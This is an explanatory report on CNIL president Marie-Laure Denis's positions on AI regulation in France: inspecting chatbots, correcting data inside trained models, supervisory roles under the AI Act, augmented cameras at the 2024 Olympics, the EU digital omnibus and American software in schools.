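Denis distinguished AI from ordinary algorithms, which follow a formula that someone wrote down. Her example of an ordinary algorithm was Parcoursup, the platform that allocates university places. An AI system works out its own formula from data by statistical means. That makes errors harder to trace, because they may come from unrepresentative training data, a poor camera or someone who tampered with the data. But she also presented AI as the latest stage of the data processing that the CNIL has regulated since 1978. This makes the CNIL look like the natural AI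 regulator, though some AI systems use no personal data.

### Inspecting a chatbot

Denis said that inspectors need to examine a chatbot at three levels:

- **The interface.** Users should know what happens to the text they type, be able to object to its later use and be able to get a copy.
- **The training data.** People should be able to see, correct and delete data about them, even if the developer copied it from public websites. Ideally, the developer should also tell them that it has the data.
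- **The model.** People's rights should apply here too, but she considered this the hardest level.

She told the deputies that it was "technically impossible" to correct data inside a trained model, because the developer would have to retrain it completely. Her example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No single parameter holds a person's date of birth, so nobody can simply look it up and change it.

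The reason she gave makes correction impractical, not impossible, since a developer can retrain a model at great expense. Methods for changing individual facts in a language model without full retraining also existed when she spoke. They are still unreliable, as an edited model may give the old answer when someone rewords the question. Denis herself suggested adding modules to correct a model's mistakes.

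Developers have less leeway under later positions from the EDPB (December 2024) and the CNIL (February 2025) than the word "impossible" suggests. They often have to find some way to deal with requests to correct memorised data.

Denis was more optimistic by January 2024. She told the Assemblée nationale that the GDPR requires organisations to use as little data as possible while AI needs enormous amounts, but that she was convinced there were answers. She compared AI to search engines, which Europe did not ban, instead giving people a right to have some results about them removed. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine can drop a link from its results, but a model has no list of facts to delete from.

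She gives a better example from medicine, in which a pharmaceutical laboratory wanted to use AI to find the factors that explain prostate cancer, and its records included women. Leaving the women out would reduce the amount of personal data without harming the research.

### Who should supervise AI in France?

In the 2023 speech, Denis also asked that the CNIL have an important role under the AI Act. Her main argument was that AI regulation and data regulation overlap so much that the same authority should have a large part in both. She cited the Conseil d'État's 2022 study in support.

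In her written answers of January 2024, Denis described three possible roles for the CNIL. It would certainly apply the GDPR to AI and explain how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. It might also coordinate the other French authorities and act as the country's single point of contact. Finally, it might become a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the rules, for systems such as biometric ones and those the state uses for policing and border control.

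She pointed to the Netherlands as an example for the coordinating role. The Dutch data protection authority coordinates the oversight of algorithms through a department that is separate from its GDPR work. This partly answers the worry that a privacy regulator would neglect AI's other effects, such as those on physical safety.

She could also cite support from the Sénat, France's Defender of Rights and the EU's data protection authorities. But not all her supporters were impartial. The Conseil d'État is her home institution, and the CNIL is one of the European bodies that recommended giving the job to data protection authorities.

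The argument for other supervisors is that the AI Act largely treats AI as a product, and someone who inspects lifts or medical devices knows dangers that a privacy lawyer may miss. According to Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*, the French government's plan follows this logic by giving each type of system to an authority that knows the sector. For example, defence and security officials in two ministries would oversee AI in critical infrastructure.

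*EU AI Act Implementation* explains that the plan involves seventeen authorities. The CNIL would oversee 15 uses of AI, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate (DGCCRF) 14 and Arcom 7. The CNIL's share includes AI that manages employees and police systems that identify people remotely in real time. The DGCCRF would handle operational coordination, so Denis would not get much of the coordinating role, but the CNIL would supervise more kinds of AI than she had suggested in 2024.

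In December 2025 the deputy Guillaume Kasbarian asked Denis who would do what among so many bodies. She replied that product regulation normally works this way, since medicines and toys also have their own regulators, and that the authorities would have ways to coordinate. A company whose software falls under several authorities would still have to deal with all of them.

Denis said at that hearing that the CNIL would take on market surveillance only if Parliament designated it. Accounts from May 2026 differ on how far the designation had progressed. According to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, the CNIL was already responsible for monitoring prohibited uses of AI and was expected to receive further tasks. MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) describes the CNIL simply as the designated supervisory authority.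 Digital Watch's account is more precise and fits better with a plan that divides the work among seventeen bodies.

### Augmented cameras

Denis often describes the CNIL's task as balancing public safety and privacy, and augmented cameras make that balance difficult. In July 2022, after a public consultation, the CNIL took the position that these cameras could affect people's freedom to demonstrate, worship and express themselves, and that Parliament should therefore set their limits.

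Parliament authorised a trial for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The law ruled out facial recognition, sound recording and automated decisions, and required an evaluation. At Parliament's request, the CNIL spent several months advising roughly ten suppliers, with particular attention to bias.

Denis told the Assemblée nationale in December 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly. False positives reached 50% to 70% for detecting weapons or people who had fallen. The software was more reliable at detecting people entering a forbidden area and vehicles driving the wrong way. She added that the heavy police presence at the Games may have made the cameras seem less useful than they would be elsewhere.

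Denis was concerned about the scale of AI surveillance as well as its accuracy. Ordinary camera surveillance is limited by how many people are watching the screens, whereas software can analyse every image, day and night. Denis said that this change of degree was close to a change in kind. She wanted to judge each use separately rather than ban them all, and considered measuring crowd density less intrusive than identifying individuals.

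La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, wants a ban and sees the Olympic trial as a way to normalise automated surveillance. Some deputies shared its concerns. Paul Molac pointed out that the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, but nobody can exercise this right against a camera analysing a public street. Élisa Martin of La France insoumise asked whether the evaluation had been rigorous and whether the CNIL had received the quarterly reports it was due.

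Denis defended the evaluation by an independent committee, two of whose members the CNIL had chosen. She believed some quarterly reports had arrived but could not say how many, and promised a written answer. The CNIL had received about twenty complaints and made about ten inspections during the Games, covering both the cameras and the QR codes that people needed to enter some areas, and it made more checks afterwards. It found no breaches, and Denis said operators had kept to the permitted uses and deleted the data. She accepted that notices to the public had not always been clear or visible.

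Her reply addresses the fear that operators would abuse the trial, but not La Quadrature du Net's objection to the technology itself, because even lawful surveillance can discourage people from joining a protest. Relying on error rates is also risky for anyone who wants to limit these cameras. As the software improves, the cameras will become more intrusive, and it will be easier to argue that they work.

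The original trial was due to end in March 2025. By December of that year, the government wanted to run it until the end of 2027. Denis said the CNIL would examine whether any wider use in municipal control rooms was necessary and proportionate. The CNIL sometimes opposes a use altogether. ActuIA's *AI Regulation* reports that it opposed smart cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops.

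### Do European rules hold back AI?

Others think Europe regulates too much. Supporters of the digital omnibus cite the cost of compliance to justify its changes to the GDPR. Kasbarian asked Denis how France could regulate AI while letting the industry grow at least as fast as in neighbouring countries.

Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the AI rules did not yet apply, and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States and 40% for China. She also argued that many people distrust AI, and that suitable rules would make them more willing to use it.

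The timing argument holds for the AI Act but not for the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Companies may also change their plans before a law takes effect. The investment figures show that Europe has another serious problem, but regulation could still be a cause of it, since strict rules might discourage investors.

Denis was more open about costs in April 2026, when she told the Assemblée nationale that compliance has real costs, which probably weigh more heavily on small organisations. She also said that studies generally cover the GDPR's costs more than its benefits. But some costs arise only once, and she thought companies overlooked the benefits. To comply, a company has to find out what data it holds and delete what it does not need. Good data protection can also help it win contracts or reassure a buyer.

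In her strongest example, the CNIL found that organisations could have prevented 80% of the largest data breaches with measures such as asking for a second proof of identity when staff log in remotely. Since January 2026, it has required this second proof for remote access to databases covering more than a million people. The example shows that a specific rule can save organisations trouble, but it has little bearing on whether the GDPR makes it harder to train an AI model.

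Denis's more relevant example for AI training was Meta, which tells users when it trains AI on their data from some of its services and gives them a form to object. She said Meta does this only because regulators fought for it, backed by the threat of losing a market of 450 million consumers. This benefits users, though a company that has to leave out data may well see it as a disadvantage.

### The digital omnibus

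In November 2025, the European Commission presented the omnibus in two parts, one on AI and one on data and other digital rules, according to the Sénat. A month later, Denis told deputies that she did not object in principle to adjusting the GDPR, given how many digital laws the EU now had. But she warned against taking it apart to satisfy foreign critics and against narrowing basic concepts such as personal data.

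By April 2026, her main objection had become the Commission's proposed definition of personal data. If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the records to a company that trains medical AI, the records are still personal data for the hospital, because it keeps the list that links the codes to the names. Under the proposal, the same records could be anonymous for the company if it had no reasonable means of identifying the patients. The company would then not have to apply the GDPR to them.

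Denis argued this would make the law more complicated because each company would have to judge how much effort counts as "reasonable", and the answer would change as technology improved. Some would get it wrong, and others would take advantage. The company in the example might pass the records to an insurer that can recognise its customers because it knows when they were in hospital. Denis wanted to keep what she called the current binary rule, under which data that can identify someone is personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, raised the same concern in a joint opinion in February 2026.

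The Commission bases its case on a judgment of 4 September 2025, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. A practical reason for this is that if a patient asked the AI company for her records, it would not know which ones were hers. Denis replied that the proposal went further than the judgment and ignored the harm it would cause.

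She has a good point about data that changes hands, but current law is less binary than she suggested. The CNIL's own test for whether an AI model is anonymous also depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The Commission's proposal is narrower because it counts only the means available to the holder, not those available to anyone else.

Denis also opposed moving some of the cookie rules into the GDPR. Under that change, the Irish or Luxembourg authority would take the lead on cookies for many large platforms, as it already does in other GDPR cases. The CNIL had received 2,000 complaints about cookies in three years, and she doubted that one or two authorities could handle complaints from all 27 countries. The CNIL has its own interest in opposing the change, since it would lose much of its control over the area that has produced its largest fines.

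The European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. Legislators had hurried these changes through to postpone some duties due to apply from 2 August 2026. The changes to the GDPR were still a proposal on 13 May 2026, when the Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026) addressed both sets of changes.

### American tools in schools

At the April 2026 hearing, Denis said that people had asked the CNIL several times about collaborative software and AI tools that American companies offer to French schools. The GDPR cannot prohibit schools from using them. She still questioned their use, because it makes France more dependent and may expose pupils' and teachers' data to risks that are hard to control.

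She was thinking partly of habit. People get used to their tools, and an organisation that has built its files, contracts and training around one supplier finds it expensive to leave. She cited a study by Cigref, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology, which found that 80% of French spending on cloud services and software goes to American companies.

The main difficulty, as she acknowledged, is that European alternatives have sometimes been missing, less capable or more expensive. A school that refuses an American tool may therefore have to accept a worse one. Refusing might also have little effect on what pupils do, since Denis had told deputies in December that 80% of pupils already used AI. That month she also renewed the CNIL's partnership with the education ministry, which includes advice on using AI.

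### The risks she names

In 2023, Denis mentioned fears about jobs, malicious uses, copyright and the illegal use of personal data. She also described technical weaknesses such as bias, false answers that chatbots present as certain, and attacks that corrupt training data. In December 2025, she emphasised automated decisions that nobody can explain, manipulated information and harm to mental health, especially among young people. She also warned that employees could leak their organisation's data by using AI agents without checking their security.

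Some researchers worry about larger dangers, such as AI systems that people can no longer control or that help someone cause mass deaths. Denis did not raise these in her 2023 speech or at the hearings of December 2025 and April 2026. These occasions dealt with data protection and digital dependence, so they provide little evidence of her views on catastrophic risk. In 2023 she spoke of people "keeping the upper hand", but she was explaining why companies and the public need practical guidance as well as rules.

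In written answers in January 2024, Denis said that France might want a national AI safety institute like those proposed in Britain and the United States, and that new bodies might be needed for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. She expected the CNIL to work with such bodies, but did not ask for it to take on the task itself. In July 2026, the CNIL and France's Council for AI and Digital Technology published a note on what AI agents mean for personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026).
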